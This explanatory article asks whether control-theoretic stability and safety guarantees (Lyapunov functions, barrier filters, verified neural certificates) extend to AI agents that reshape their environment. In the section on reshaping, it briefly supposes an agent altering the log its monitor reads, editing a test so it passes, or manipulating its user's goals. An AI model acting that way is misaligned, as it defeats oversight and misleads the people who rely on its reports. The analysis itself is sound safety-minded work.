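# Can closed-loop stability guarantees extend to AI agents that reshape their own environment?

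## What a closed-loop guarantee promises

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering concerned with steering a system by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. Thermostats and cruise control use its methods, as do the systems that keep aircraft level. The plant is the system being controlled, and the controller is the device or program that chooses the actions. Together they form a closed loop, because each of the controller's actions changes what it measures next. According to *Physical AI* (2026), control theory studies the conditions under which such a loop "remains stable, accurate, and safe". For many machines, engineers can establish these conditions by mathematical proof.

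AI systems are now part of the same kind of loop. A language agent, a language model that acts through software tools and reads the results, edits files that it will later read again. A recommender system learns from users whose tastes it has helped to form. Whether the proofs apply to such systems depends on exactly what they guarantee, which is easiest to see in a loop small enough to work out by hand.

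### One number in a loop

Take a chemical reactor in which heat speeds up the reaction. Let x be the number of degrees by which the reactor exceeds its intended temperature. Left alone, the excess grows by a tenth every minute. A regulator measures x once a minute and removes k·x degrees, so that

x(next) = 1.1·x − k·x = a·x, where a = 1.1 − k.

Here x is the state, the quantity that, together with future inputs, determines how the system develops. The 1.1 comes from the plant and k from the controller, and the loop's behaviour depends only on the difference between them. If the system starts 10 degrees too hot, the temperature changes differently under each of three regulator settings.

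| Setting | a | After 1 minute | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| k = 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| k = 0 (off) | 1.1 | 11 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 25.9 | 1,174 |

No real reactor would follow the last row to its end. Something would burst, and the equation would stop applying.

The point x = 0 is an equilibrium, a state that the loop does not leave once it is there. It is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε at all later times t, which means that small disturbances stay small. The equilibrium is stable for a = 0.5 and a = 1, but not for a = 1.1. Asymptotic stability also requires that x(t) → 0 for every starting point close enough to the equilibrium, so that small disturbances die out. Of the three values, only a = 0.5 gives asymptotic stability.

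Nobody can tabulate every path of a system with thousands of variables. In the 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a method that doesn't require it. Suppose F is the rule that takes the state to the next state. A Lyapunov function is a continuous function V with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and V(F(x)) < V(x) whenever x is not 0. It behaves like energy in a system with friction, falling along every path until the system is at rest. In the reactor with a = 0.5, V(x) = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value each minute. Checking the inequality at every state replaces simulating infinitely many paths. Such a function is called a certificate, which is an object whose checked properties prove the guarantee.

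Settling down and staying out of harm are different properties. A set S of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in S never leaves it, meaning that x(0) in S implies x(t) in S for all later t. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, relate these properties to an old distinction in computer science between safety and liveness. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually happen. Forward invariance is an example of safety, and asymptotic stability is an example of liveness. They prove safety with a control barrier function, which limits the controller to actions that keep the system inside S.

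With a more powerful regulator, k = 1.6, a becomes −0.5. The excess goes from 10 to −5, then to 2.5, then to −1.25, and dies out as quickly as before. But if the mixture solidifies at 4 degrees below target, the first step is a disaster, even though the equilibrium is provably stable. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an asymptotically stable set is always forward invariant, meaning that a loop that starts in the set never leaves it. Here that set is the single point 0. The plant's owner needs the mixture to stay in a different set, everything warmer than 4 degrees below target, and the loop leaves that set on the first step.

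Two further definitions deal with disturbances and with comparing paths. Suppose that something outside the loop adds a disturbance d at each step. The loop is input-to-state stable if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d|),

where β fades to zero as time passes and γ grows from zero with the size of the disturbance. Bounded disturbances then cause only bounded deviations, and the effect of the starting point wears off. If warm air adds or removes at most 1 degree a minute, the reactor with a = 0.5 obeys |x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t·|x(0)| + 2, so in the long run it stays within about 2 degrees of its target.

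The rule F is a contraction if, for some fixed κ below 1, |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ κ·|x − y| for all x and y. This means that two copies of the same system, started at different points, move closer together at every step. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, trace the idea to a 1922 theorem of Stefan Banach. A contraction has exactly one equilibrium, and every path converges to it exponentially fast. The theorem is attractive for learning systems because it applies even when designers don't know beforehand where the equilibrium is, as is usually the case.

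### The conditions behind the proof

All of these guarantees are conditional, and for the reactor each condition can be quantified. The proof for k = 0.6 assumes that the excess grows by 10% a minute. If the true figure is 70%, then a = 1.1 and the same regulator can no longer stabilize the reactor.

The guarantee also assumes that the system starts within a certain range of states. A real cooler has a maximum cooling rate, say 6 degrees a minute. Above an excess of 60 degrees, the reaction adds heat faster than the cooler can remove it, and the temperature runs away whatever k the designer chose. The starting states from which a system returns make up its region of attraction, and a guarantee is of little use without some idea of that region's size.

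Disturbances need a bound too. One extra degree of heat every minute lowers the reactor's point of no return from 60 to 50. Without a bound, ordinary input-to-state stability fails, as *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) shows for Gaussian noise, which can produce shocks of any size. If each step carries even a tiny chance of a shock big enough to throw the system out of its bounds, the chance of avoiding every such shock approaches zero as the number of steps grows. With one chance in a thousand per step, the odds of getting through a thousand steps are about 37%. The paper instead proves a bound that holds with high probability over a finite period.

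This condition is hard to establish for language models. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a language model sends settings to a fast conventional controller. Du and Chan treat a hallucination, a plausible but wrong output, as a disturbance whose size is bounded in probability. If the bound holds and the inner loop is input-to-state stable, the whole system has a weaker form of stability. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and the name is fair, because each application would have to justify the assumed bound.

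Finally, the proof covers only one kind of controller. The reactor's regulator acts every minute on a fresh reading. If it used readings two minutes old, with k still at 0.6, the temperature would keep swinging above and below its target without ever settling. The proof also doesn't cover a regulator that rewrites its own rule. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) distinguish autonomy, which is acting without outside help under a fixed rule, from agency, which is the authority to change the rule's parameters, choice of strategy, internal structure or goal during operation. They derive stability conditions for systems with agency, but concede that the bounds these conditions require may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions.

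### Changing a state and changing the rules

Every controller changes the state of its surroundings. The reactor's regulator lowers x, for example, and the proof already accounts for that change. An agent reshapes its environment only when it changes the rules by which the surroundings respond, are measured or are judged.

Suppose the coolant leaves scale in the pipes. Let c be the cooler's effectiveness, which starts at 1 and falls by one hundredth for each degree of heat removed. The loop becomes x(next) = (1.1 − 0.6·c)·x, and it stops correcting once c falls below one sixth. Each upset pushes the reactor 10 degrees too hot, and the next comes only after the reactor recovers. It recovers from the first five upsets, a little more slowly each time. During the sixth, c drops below the threshold before the excess heat is gone, and the temperature keeps climbing. The original certificate was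 correct for its model, but the controller's own actions made that model inaccurate, and the five recoveries gave little warning of this.

Mathematically, this is still an ordinary closed loop, with two state variables, x and c. Eslami and Yu take this approach, combining memory, parameters and goals with the physical state in one enlarged state. Whether something counts as a state or a rule therefore depends on the model. But enlarging the state only helps if someone knows the equation for c. An engineer can measure how fast scale builds up in a pipe, but it is much harder to find an equation for how a user's tastes change.

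An agent may reshape four things:

- The dynamics, or how the surroundings respond to an action. The scale in the pipes is one case, and a trading program so large that other traders change their habits because of it is another.
- The measurements. A software agent with access to a log file can alter the record from which its own monitor works.
- The standard of success. An agent whose task is to make a test pass may edit the test, and an assistant may talk its user into wanting something easier.
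- The data or people it learns from, as when a model's output ends up in the training text of its successor.

Stability guarantees are still possible under such changes. Davydov and Bullo describe a result for continuous-time systems that contract at a rate c (a different c from the cooler's) while an external parameter changes. The system follows its moving equilibrium, and its distance from that equilibrium is eventually at most ℓ/c² times the parameter's maximum speed, where ℓ measures how strongly the parameter affects the system. Halving c quadruples this bound. The system can therefore tolerate slow drift, provided that it contracts at every value the parameter takes and that the parameter's speed has a known limit. When the agent itself changes the parameter, someone must prove that the agent's behavior satisfies both conditions.

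### Where the controller ends

So far we have assumed that the controller is separate from the plant. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what this assumption leaves out. Alexei plays a video game. He acts on it through button presses and observes it through pixels, he can hold the entire game in his mind, and nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no clean input and output channels, she is smaller than her world and so cannot store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same kind of changeable parts as everything around her.

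A classical controller is in Alexei's position, and each of Emmy's problems undermines a different condition of the proof. Without fixed channels, there is no settled rule F to prove anything about. A model that has to fit inside the agent will be wrong in places, so the proof needs a bound on the errors. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the size limit: the capacity of an agent that runs inside its environment is limited by its finite set of internal states. And if the world can alter the agent's parts, the kind of controller is no longer fixed. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A language agent that can edit its own instruction file violates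 that assumption.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of unsolved problems in reasoning, and it does not prove that embedded agents form unstable loops. A thermostat is also embedded in the room it heats. Its circuits warm its sensor slightly, but it works well enough because the effect is small. The split between controller and plant is an approximation, and we need to find out how large the error is for an AI agent.

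The boundary between a controller and the system it controls can also be drawn in more than one place. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. They add, from earlier work, that important quantities in reinforcement learning, including which policy is optimal, can change with the boundary. Language agents show the same ambiguity. Du and Chan place the language model above the controller, as its supervisor. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, nearly reverse this arrangement. They treat the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and checks its output, as the controller, and the model as the policy under its control. They also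 call stability a property of the harness and not of the model, which seems too strong, since the next state also depends on what the model produces. Either boundary can be useful, but a proof made for one does not transfer to the other without further work.

### Three questions

However we draw such a loop, we can ask whether it settles, whether it stays out of danger, and whether the outcome is good.

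The answers can differ even for the reactor. With k = 1.6, it settled but froze on the way. With k back at 0.6 and a thermometer that reads 5 degrees too low, the loop becomes x(next) = 0.5·x + 3. This is still a contraction with factor one half, so the proof of convergence holds. From 10 degrees above target, the reactor goes to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and settles at 6. If the vessel can stand 15 degrees above target, it stays safe, but the reactor remains 6 degrees too hot and spoils every batch.

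Control theory has well-developed tools for the first two questions. For the third, it mostly relies on the designer to decide which state counts as zero before the analysis begins. Learning systems have a similar gap. A model can be performatively stable, meaning it best fits the data its own deployment produces, and still be a poor model to deploy. If an agent can also alter its measurements or its standard of success, its own readings cannot answer the third question, and someone has to check the result with an instrument the agent has not altered.

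## A robot kept from a wall by a control barrier function

A control barrier function can keep a control loop safe without any knowledge of the controller inside it. The proof holds whether the commands come from a textbook formula, a neural network or a person with a joystick. This makes it attractive for AI systems, whose inner workings are hard to analyse. However, the method depends on accurate knowledge of how the surroundings respond, and a robot driving towards a wall shows what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

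### The condition and the filter

The robot is at position x on a straight track, and its controller chooses its speed u. The wall is at w, so the gap between them is h = w − x. The safe set is h ≥ 0. While the wall stands still, the gap changes at the rate dh/dt = −u.

Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a set is forward invariant exactly when h never decreases at the set's boundary. For the robot, this means only that it must not be moving forward at the moment it touches the wall. A robot that drove at full speed and stopped instantly on contact would pass. The modern condition applies inside the safe set as well:

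dh/dt ≥ −α·h, with α > 0.

The inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh lets the gap h shrink no faster than α times its current size. Every path that obeys it satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so a robot that starts away from the wall never reaches it. Substituting dh/dt = −u gives the robot's speed limit, u ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 10 m/s from 10 metres away, 1 m/s from 1 metre, and 1 cm/s from 1 centimetre.

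The same idea works for any system of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, where f describes how the state moves by itself and g how the command affects it. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available command satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is dh/dt written out. The α on the right can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the straight line αh, a common choice. Ames and colleagues state the main theorem: if h meets this condition and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, then any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. A converse holds for closed and bounded sets. If some controller can keep the system inside, then h is a control barrier function, so the condition is no stricter than necessary.

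To enforce the inequality, a safety filter takes the command u_nom that the controller proposes and solves a small optimization:

minimize (u − u_nom)² subject to the inequality above.

The filter outputs the safe command closest to the proposal, which for the robot is the smaller of u_nom and αh. It leaves a proposal of 4 m/s unchanged at 10 metres and cuts it to 2 m/s at 2 metres.

The barrier inequality doesn't make the robot move toward its goal, since a parked robot satisfies it. Ames and colleagues therefore add a Lyapunov condition for progress to the same optimization, with a slack variable that allows this condition to be violated with a penalty. When progress and safety conflict, the barrier inequality still holds and the robot makes less progress.

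### A wall that moves

Now let the wall advance at 0.5 m/s without the filter's designer knowing. The true rate is dh/dt = −u − 0.5. If the robot starts 10 metres away and drives at the filter's limit, the gap is

h(t) = 10.5·e^(−t) − 0.5,

which reaches zero after ln 21, or about 3.0 seconds. The filter enforces its inequality correctly the whole time. As the gap closes the robot slows to a crawl, but the wall does not.

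The formula levels off at −0.5, so the error is limited. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under bounded disturbances, a somewhat larger set stays invariant in place of the original one. If h = 0 were a painted line with half a metre of free space behind it, the robot would hit nothing. With a real wall, the designer has to move the line to half a metre in front of the wall, which changes the speed limit to u ≤ α(h − 0.5).

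*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) derives the same limit in a different way. Its environmental control barrier function includes the surroundings' own motion in dh/dt, which here changes the limit to u ≤ αh − 0.5. The original guarantee then holds again, provided the robot can reverse. When the gap is below half a metre, the permitted speed is negative, so the robot must back away. A robot that cannot reverse can only stop at half a metre, and the wall reaches it one second later. No filter can prevent this collision, because at h = 0 none of the robot's available commands satisfies the inequality.

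The correction also requires measurements of the wall's position and speed. Molnar and colleagues allow for errors in both, as long as the errors have known bounds, by subtracting a worst-case penalty. If the wall's position is measured to within 0.2 metres and its speed to within 0.1 m/s, the penalty lowers the robot's permitted speed by 0.3 m/s. In their cruise-control example, an automated car follows a human driver whose position and speed it measures imperfectly. The car violates the safety limit with the plain filter but stays within it when the penalty is included.

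### A wall that the robot moves

In the theory of Molnar and colleagues, the environment moves independently of the control input. Suppose instead that the robot drags a cable that pulls the wall k metres closer for every metre the robot travels. Then dh/dt = −(1 + k)·u. The robot is now reshaping its environment in a small way, so its commands no longer have the effect that the filter's model predicts.

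This is harmless in continuous time. At the filter's limit, the gap follows h(t) = 10·e^(−(1+k)t), which shrinks faster than intended but never reaches zero, however large k is. The wall moves only when the robot does, and the robot's speed approaches zero as the gap shrinks.

A real filter runs on a computer, which updates the command at intervals and holds it in between. If it holds each command for T seconds, every step multiplies the gap by 1 − (1 + k)·α·T. For α = 1 and T = 0.5, a robot that starts 10 metres away has the following gap after half a second:

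| Pull k | Continuous updates | Command held for 0.5 s | Factor per held step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 m | 5 m | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 m | 2.5 m | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3.7 m | 0 m | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 m | −2.5 m (collision) | −0.25 |

Either of two changes keeps the robot from hitting the wall at k = 1.5. If the designer knows k, lowering the speed limit to αh/(1 + k) brings the factor back to 0.5. Otherwise, updating the command every tenth of a second makes the factor 0.75. The robot stays clear of the wall under this kind of reshaping if the filter's model includes the reshaping, or if the reshaping is weak enough relative to the update rate to keep (1 + k)·α·T below 1.

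The filter needs the value of k even if it can measure the wall's speed. Before the robot starts, the filter measures a wall at rest and permits a command of 10 m/s. That command sets the wall moving at 15 m/s, so the measurement is out of date as soon as the robot acts on it.

The harmless result in continuous time also depends on the wall stopping when the robot stops. Suppose each metre of travel permanently raises the wall's speed by 0.05 m/s. The effect is small at first but accumulates, and a robot driving at the filter's limit hits the wall after about 3.2 seconds, even with continuous updates. The wall now keeps moving when the robot stops, and acting more gently is not enough once an agent has started a process that continues without it.

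Holding commands constant between updates can violate a barrier even when the agent doesn't reshape its environment. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, note that such cases are easy to construct, and derive stricter conditions that remain valid between updates. One of these conditions subtracts a margin equal to half the time step multiplied by the fastest rate at which dh/dt can change. For a robot moving at constant speed toward a fixed wall, this margin is zero and the condition reduces to α·T ≤ 1. For most systems the margin is positive and grows with the time step, so a machine with a slow computer has to stay further from the boundary. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations. It proves that a slightly expanded set stays invariant if the error from holding commands is small enough,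 which fast sampling can ensure.

### What the guarantee needs

Besides an accurate model, the proof needs an accurate measurement of the robot's state. If the rangefinder reads 0.3 metres too long, the true gap approaches −0.3 metres and the robot hits the wall, just as it did when the wall moved. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier filter drives a system back towards the safe set after noise has pushed it out. This helps if the boundary is a painted line, which the robot can cross and then return from, but it can't undo a collision with a wall.

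The robot also needs enough actuator power to stop in time. So far we have assumed that it can change speed instantly, but a real robot has to brake. At 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 4 m/s every second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so a gap of 10 metres is too small. One remedy in Ames and colleagues' survey is to choose a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking, and redefine h as the smallest gap that the manoeuvre would leave. The safe set then shrinks to the states from which the robot can still stop in time. Finding such a set is often difficult. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which the optimization has no solution because the safety condition conflicts with the actuator limits. For linear systems, it provides tests that identify, in advance, a region where a solution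 always exists.

Finally, the safe set has to stay fixed, or change only in ways the model includes, because the theorem applies to one particular h. If somebody changes w in the software from 10 to 12, the filter will enforce the new limit as reliably as the old one, and the robot will hit the wall.

### When the model is partly unknown

When the model is uncertain, a robust barrier function enforces the limit that is safe in the worst case. If the designer knows only that k lies between 0 and 1.5, the robust speed limit is αh/2.5, or 4 m/s at 10 metres. This is safe for every k in the range, but needlessly slow if k is zero. If the range is wide enough, the robust filter may find no acceptable command, even when a safe one exists.

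An adaptive barrier function estimates the unknown quantities during operation and uses the estimates in the constraint. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) developed a version that keeps the system away from the boundary of its safe set. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) assumes that the unknown parameters lie in a known set, so the system can use more of its safe set.

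Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, compares the robust and adaptive approaches in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. A car of 1,650 kg would like to travel at 26 m/s but is following a slower vehicle. It has to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind, so h = D − 1.8·v, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead and v is the car's own speed. The filter does not know the car's rolling resistance or air drag. Over 100 seconds, both versions kept h positive:

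| | Closest approach to the limit | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2.81 m | 6.27 m |
| Adaptive | 0.17 m | 0.53 m |

The adaptive filter's estimates never converged to the true values, but the safety proof does not require them to. They did not converge because driving at a nearly constant speed provides too little information about drag. In another of Kamaldar's simulations, the robust filter failed entirely when a drone had to fly through a 0.4-metre gap in an unknown crosswind. The adaptive method is better where its assumptions hold, but a clearance of 17 centimetres leaves little margin for anything those assumptions omit.

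Kamaldar's method assumes that the unknown parameters are constant. Kamaldar suggests treating slow drift as an additional disturbance and leaves a full treatment to future work. The parameters must also enter the equations separately from the command u, which rules out k because it multiplies u. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) allows unknown parameters that multiply the command. Its method starts with a worst-case range for the parameters and narrows it using data from operation. Existing methods could therefore handle an unknown but constant pull on the wall, but a pull that changes as the robot learns to drive differently is much harder to handle.

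All these methods need an initial bound, and the bound can rest on fairly weak evidence. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (Das, Wei and Burdick, 2023) simulates a car that has 20% less drag than its model and responds 50% more strongly to the throttle and brakes. The plain filter lets the car violate its safe distance, and adding the paper's uncertainty estimator prevents this. The proof requires known limits on the size of the modelling error and on how quickly it can change. Das and colleagues obtained these limits by running the simulation for a range of possible scenarios. That is reasonable for a car, because an engineer can more or less list its possible faults, but it would be a weaker argument for an environment that reacts to the controller in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

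### A language model above the filter

Engineers usually add a language model to such a system as a slow supervisor, an arrangement that Du and Chan survey. Every few seconds or minutes, the model reads instructions, logs and measurements and returns settings, such as a destination, a constraint or a controller gain. The fast loop acts every few milliseconds and keeps these settings until the next successful call. For the robot, the language model might set the destination while the filter enforces u ≤ αh.

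This arrangement turns the language model's weaknesses into problems that control engineers already know. Its response time is a delay, and a failed call is a lost message. Du and Chan's design template treats hallucination as a bounded disturbance. They write the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error, and assume that the probability of an error larger than ε is at most a known β(ε). If the controller's command changes by at most L times any change in its settings, the error disturbs the command by at most L·|δ|.

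The justification for the bound on δ depends on what the language model controls. If the model only proposes speeds, no bound is needed to keep the robot off the wall, because the filter reduces any speed that is too high. The robot may still go to the wrong place. If the model chooses α, a line of code that rejects values above 2 provides the bound, whatever the model outputs. With commands held for half a second, any α up to 2 is safe, whereas α = 3 would multiply the gap by −0.5.

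Range checks cannot catch a wrong fact from the language model if the value is plausible. Suppose the model reports from a camera image that the wall is 12 metres away when it is 10. The value passes the check, and the filter will let the robot drive into the wall. Delay adds to the error, because a wall moving at 0.5 m/s covers 2 metres if the model takes four seconds to answer.

For errors like these, the bound has to come from evidence about the model itself, and Du and Chan concede that this evidence is missing. They write that the error is "not yet a bounded disturbance", since a language model can be confident when it is wrong and its output probabilities do not reveal its true error rate. They list conformal prediction as one possible remedy. This technique uses a model's mistakes on test cases to calculate how many candidate answers to keep so that the right one is included with a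 chosen probability. In its standard form, it requires new cases to resemble the test cases. A supervisor that reshapes its surroundings can violate that requirement, because its earlier decisions can lead to situations that the tests did not include. The bound would have to hold at each call given everything the model has already done, and Du and Chan's inequality does not include this condition.

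In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the supervisor even more authority. A language model translates a driver's instructions into the safe set itself and into settings for an estimator of unknown quantities such as road friction. A fast inner loop computes Ψ, the probability that the car stays in the safe set over a given future period, and limits how quickly Ψ may fall. The constraint has the same form as the robot's, with Ψ − (1 − ε) in place of h. They prove that if Ψ starts above 1 − ε, its expected value never drops below that level. They test the method in simulated lane keeping on slippery roads.

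The theorem assumes that the estimator's beliefs and the safe set are correct. Ψ is an average over the estimator's current beliefs about the road, so it can be high on an unsafe road if those beliefs are wrong. The language model writes the safe set, so if it misreads an instruction and draws the lane a metre too wide, the certificate will apply to the wider lane. The outer loop feeds records of past performance back to a language model, which can correct mistakes between runs, but the proof does not cover this step.

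Du and Chan find that guarantees generally weaken as the language model moves closer to the fast loop. They are weakest for systems such as RT-2, in which the model issues the robot's actions directly, and strongest when the model finishes its work before the loop starts. LLM4PLC, for example, uses a language model to write programs for industrial controllers, and conventional tools verify each program before anyone runs it. If the specification is right, a faulty program fails the check, so this approach needs no bound on hallucination.

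## A neural-network controller with a checked Lyapunov function

Engineers can also verify a neural-network controller before running it. They can't judge a network with thousands of weights by reading it, but if it comes with a Lyapunov function, a computer can check that the function decreases along every path. Such a function is hard to find by hand for most nonlinear systems, so researchers train a second network to represent it.

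### Learning from counterexamples

A small system with no controller shows how the search works. Let x and y change at the rates

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

In continuous time, a Lyapunov function V has to satisfy dV/dt < 0 everywhere except at the equilibrium, here the origin. A natural first guess is V = x² + y², for which

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − y) − 2y².

This is negative wherever y is below 1, so spot checks near the origin find no violation. But at (3, 2), V rises at a rate of 10, which makes that point a counterexample. The designer can try another V, or keep this one and claim convergence only from a smaller region. The set where V is below 6.75, a disc with a radius of about 2.6, contains no counterexample, so x² + y² is enough to prove that every path starting in the disc converges to the origin.

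Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, automated this search and extended it to the controller. Their learner adjusts V and the controller together to reduce the average, over a sample of states, of

max(0, −V) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)².

Each term is zero when its condition holds. A zero average over the samples doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold between them, so a second program, the falsifier, searches the whole region for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. Any such state is added to the training set, and the learner starts again. The loop ends when the search finds no counterexample.

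The falsifier is dReal, an SMT solver (a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas). Its small numerical tolerance can cause false alarms, but if it finds no violation, none exists in the region it searched. For an inverted pendulum with two state variables, training took 26 seconds and checking took less than one second. For a two-link balancing robot with four state variables, training took 100 minutes and checking took 8 minutes.

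*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) pointed out a flaw in these proofs. The earlier method did not force the controller to give the right command at the target, so the target might not be an equilibrium. The falsifier could miss this because it skipped a small ball around the target, where dV/dt is too close to zero for a reliable numerical test.

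Later work builds more of the conditions into the networks. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that maps different states to different points. V is then zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so only its decrease has to be checked. The search for counterexamples has also improved. *Hyperlyve* (2026) divides the state space into the regions on which V is linear and returns a counterexample from every region that contains one. It verifies valid functions in seconds in cases where two other tools reach a one-hour limit.

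### What the recent proofs cover

Most current verifiers use branch and bound, dividing the region into boxes and calculating an upper bound on dV/dt for each. A box passes if its bound is negative. Otherwise, the verifier splits it and tries again. The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) reduces the number of boxes by bounding the networks' second and third derivatives, which gives tighter bounds on each box. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) certifies contraction instead, and includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective.

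| Work | System (state variables) | Certified region | What the proof shows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cart balancing a pole (4) | Volume of about 306 | Paths reach a small set around the target | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane (6) | One level set of V | Paths stay in the region | 58 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | Inverted pendulum (2) | 72% of the state box | Paths stay in the region and end up near the target, despite small disturbances | 1 second |
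| Wei and colleagues | Cart balancing a pole (4) | 5% of the state box | Same | 14 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm (8) | Part of a box with joint angles within 0.6 radians | Same | 9.5 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions (10) | Box of ±10 m, ±5 m/s and ±22.5° of tilt | Paths approach each other while they and the shortest route between them stay inside | 11 minutes, including training |

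The times are not directly comparable. If both cart-pole studies measure in metres, radians and seconds, the region that took 21 hours is roughly 600 times as large as the one that took 14 seconds. For a drone with 12 state variables, Li and colleagues could not complete a formal check. All of the more than one million paths they simulated converged, but a longer search often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

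Each certificate applies to one fixed set of weights, so a controller that is trained further needs a new check. The certificate also covers only a bounded region. A path can leave a box while V is still falling, so *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, certifies only the part of the box where V is below some level ρ, and checks that no step from there leads out of the box. Paths that start in this set stay in it, because leaving would require V to rise. The ten-variable drone has no such guarantee, and in simulation some of its paths left the certified box and later returned.

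The certificate also depends on the model of the plant. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the plant is a small neural network trained to approximate a drone. A successful check proves a property of that approximation, but someone still has to establish how closely it matches a drone.

Many of these proofs also leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that such a proof can show that the system gets near the target, but not that it converges there. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) closes this gap with a separate bound for the neighbourhood.

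### Certificates proposed by language models

A language model can supply the candidate, because the check doesn't depend on where the candidate came from. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) give a model the equations of a system, and the model writes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, for the controller. Their software turns the requirements into separate inequalities and tests each at sampled states. It then sends most of the surviving inequalities to SMT solvers with a limit of 30 seconds each. If the solvers reach no conclusion, a language-model agent tries to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The agent can change the proof but not the statement being proved. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the first model, which has up to five attempts per system.

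In one example, the system has to stay inside the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, so the certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂² has to rise at every point of the circle. The equations contain a cosine, and the only solver that could handle this inequality ran out of time. The agent's third Lean proof succeeded. It splits the certificate's rate of change into four terms. Two add up to at least 1, another is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative, so the certificate rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

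The full method verified 81 of 105 systems. First proposals without feedback accounted for 63, while a version restricted to SMT solvers verified 57 and one restricted to Lean verified 60. Five earlier tools could together handle 51 of the systems. They verified 19 by their own criteria, but only 11 of those results held when Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions, with no numerical tolerance or excluded neighbourhood. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the same 51. LLM2Cert's candidates are short formulas, so these results do not show that the approach would work for large neural controllers.

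Cao and colleagues count a candidate as rejected if a solver or sampling finds a violation, and as unresolved if time runs out. Neither result means the system is unstable.

### A stable system with no polynomial certificate

The two-variable system from earlier shows why. The guess x² + y² failed at (3, 2), and every other polynomial fails somewhere. A path that starts at (k, k) passes through (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k. From (10, 10), for example, it passes through (8103, 1). A Lyapunov function has to be smaller at the second point than at the first. But as k increases, a polynomial's value at (k, k) grows only like a power of k, while its value at (e^(k−1), 1) grows exponentially unless the polynomial is constant along the line y = 1. It must therefore be constant along that line, and the same argument with paths that start at (k, αk) shows that it must be constant along every line y =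 α with α > 0. The polynomial therefore cannot depend on x, so it has the same value at (1, 0) as at the origin, which is zero, but a Lyapunov function has to be positive at (1, 0).

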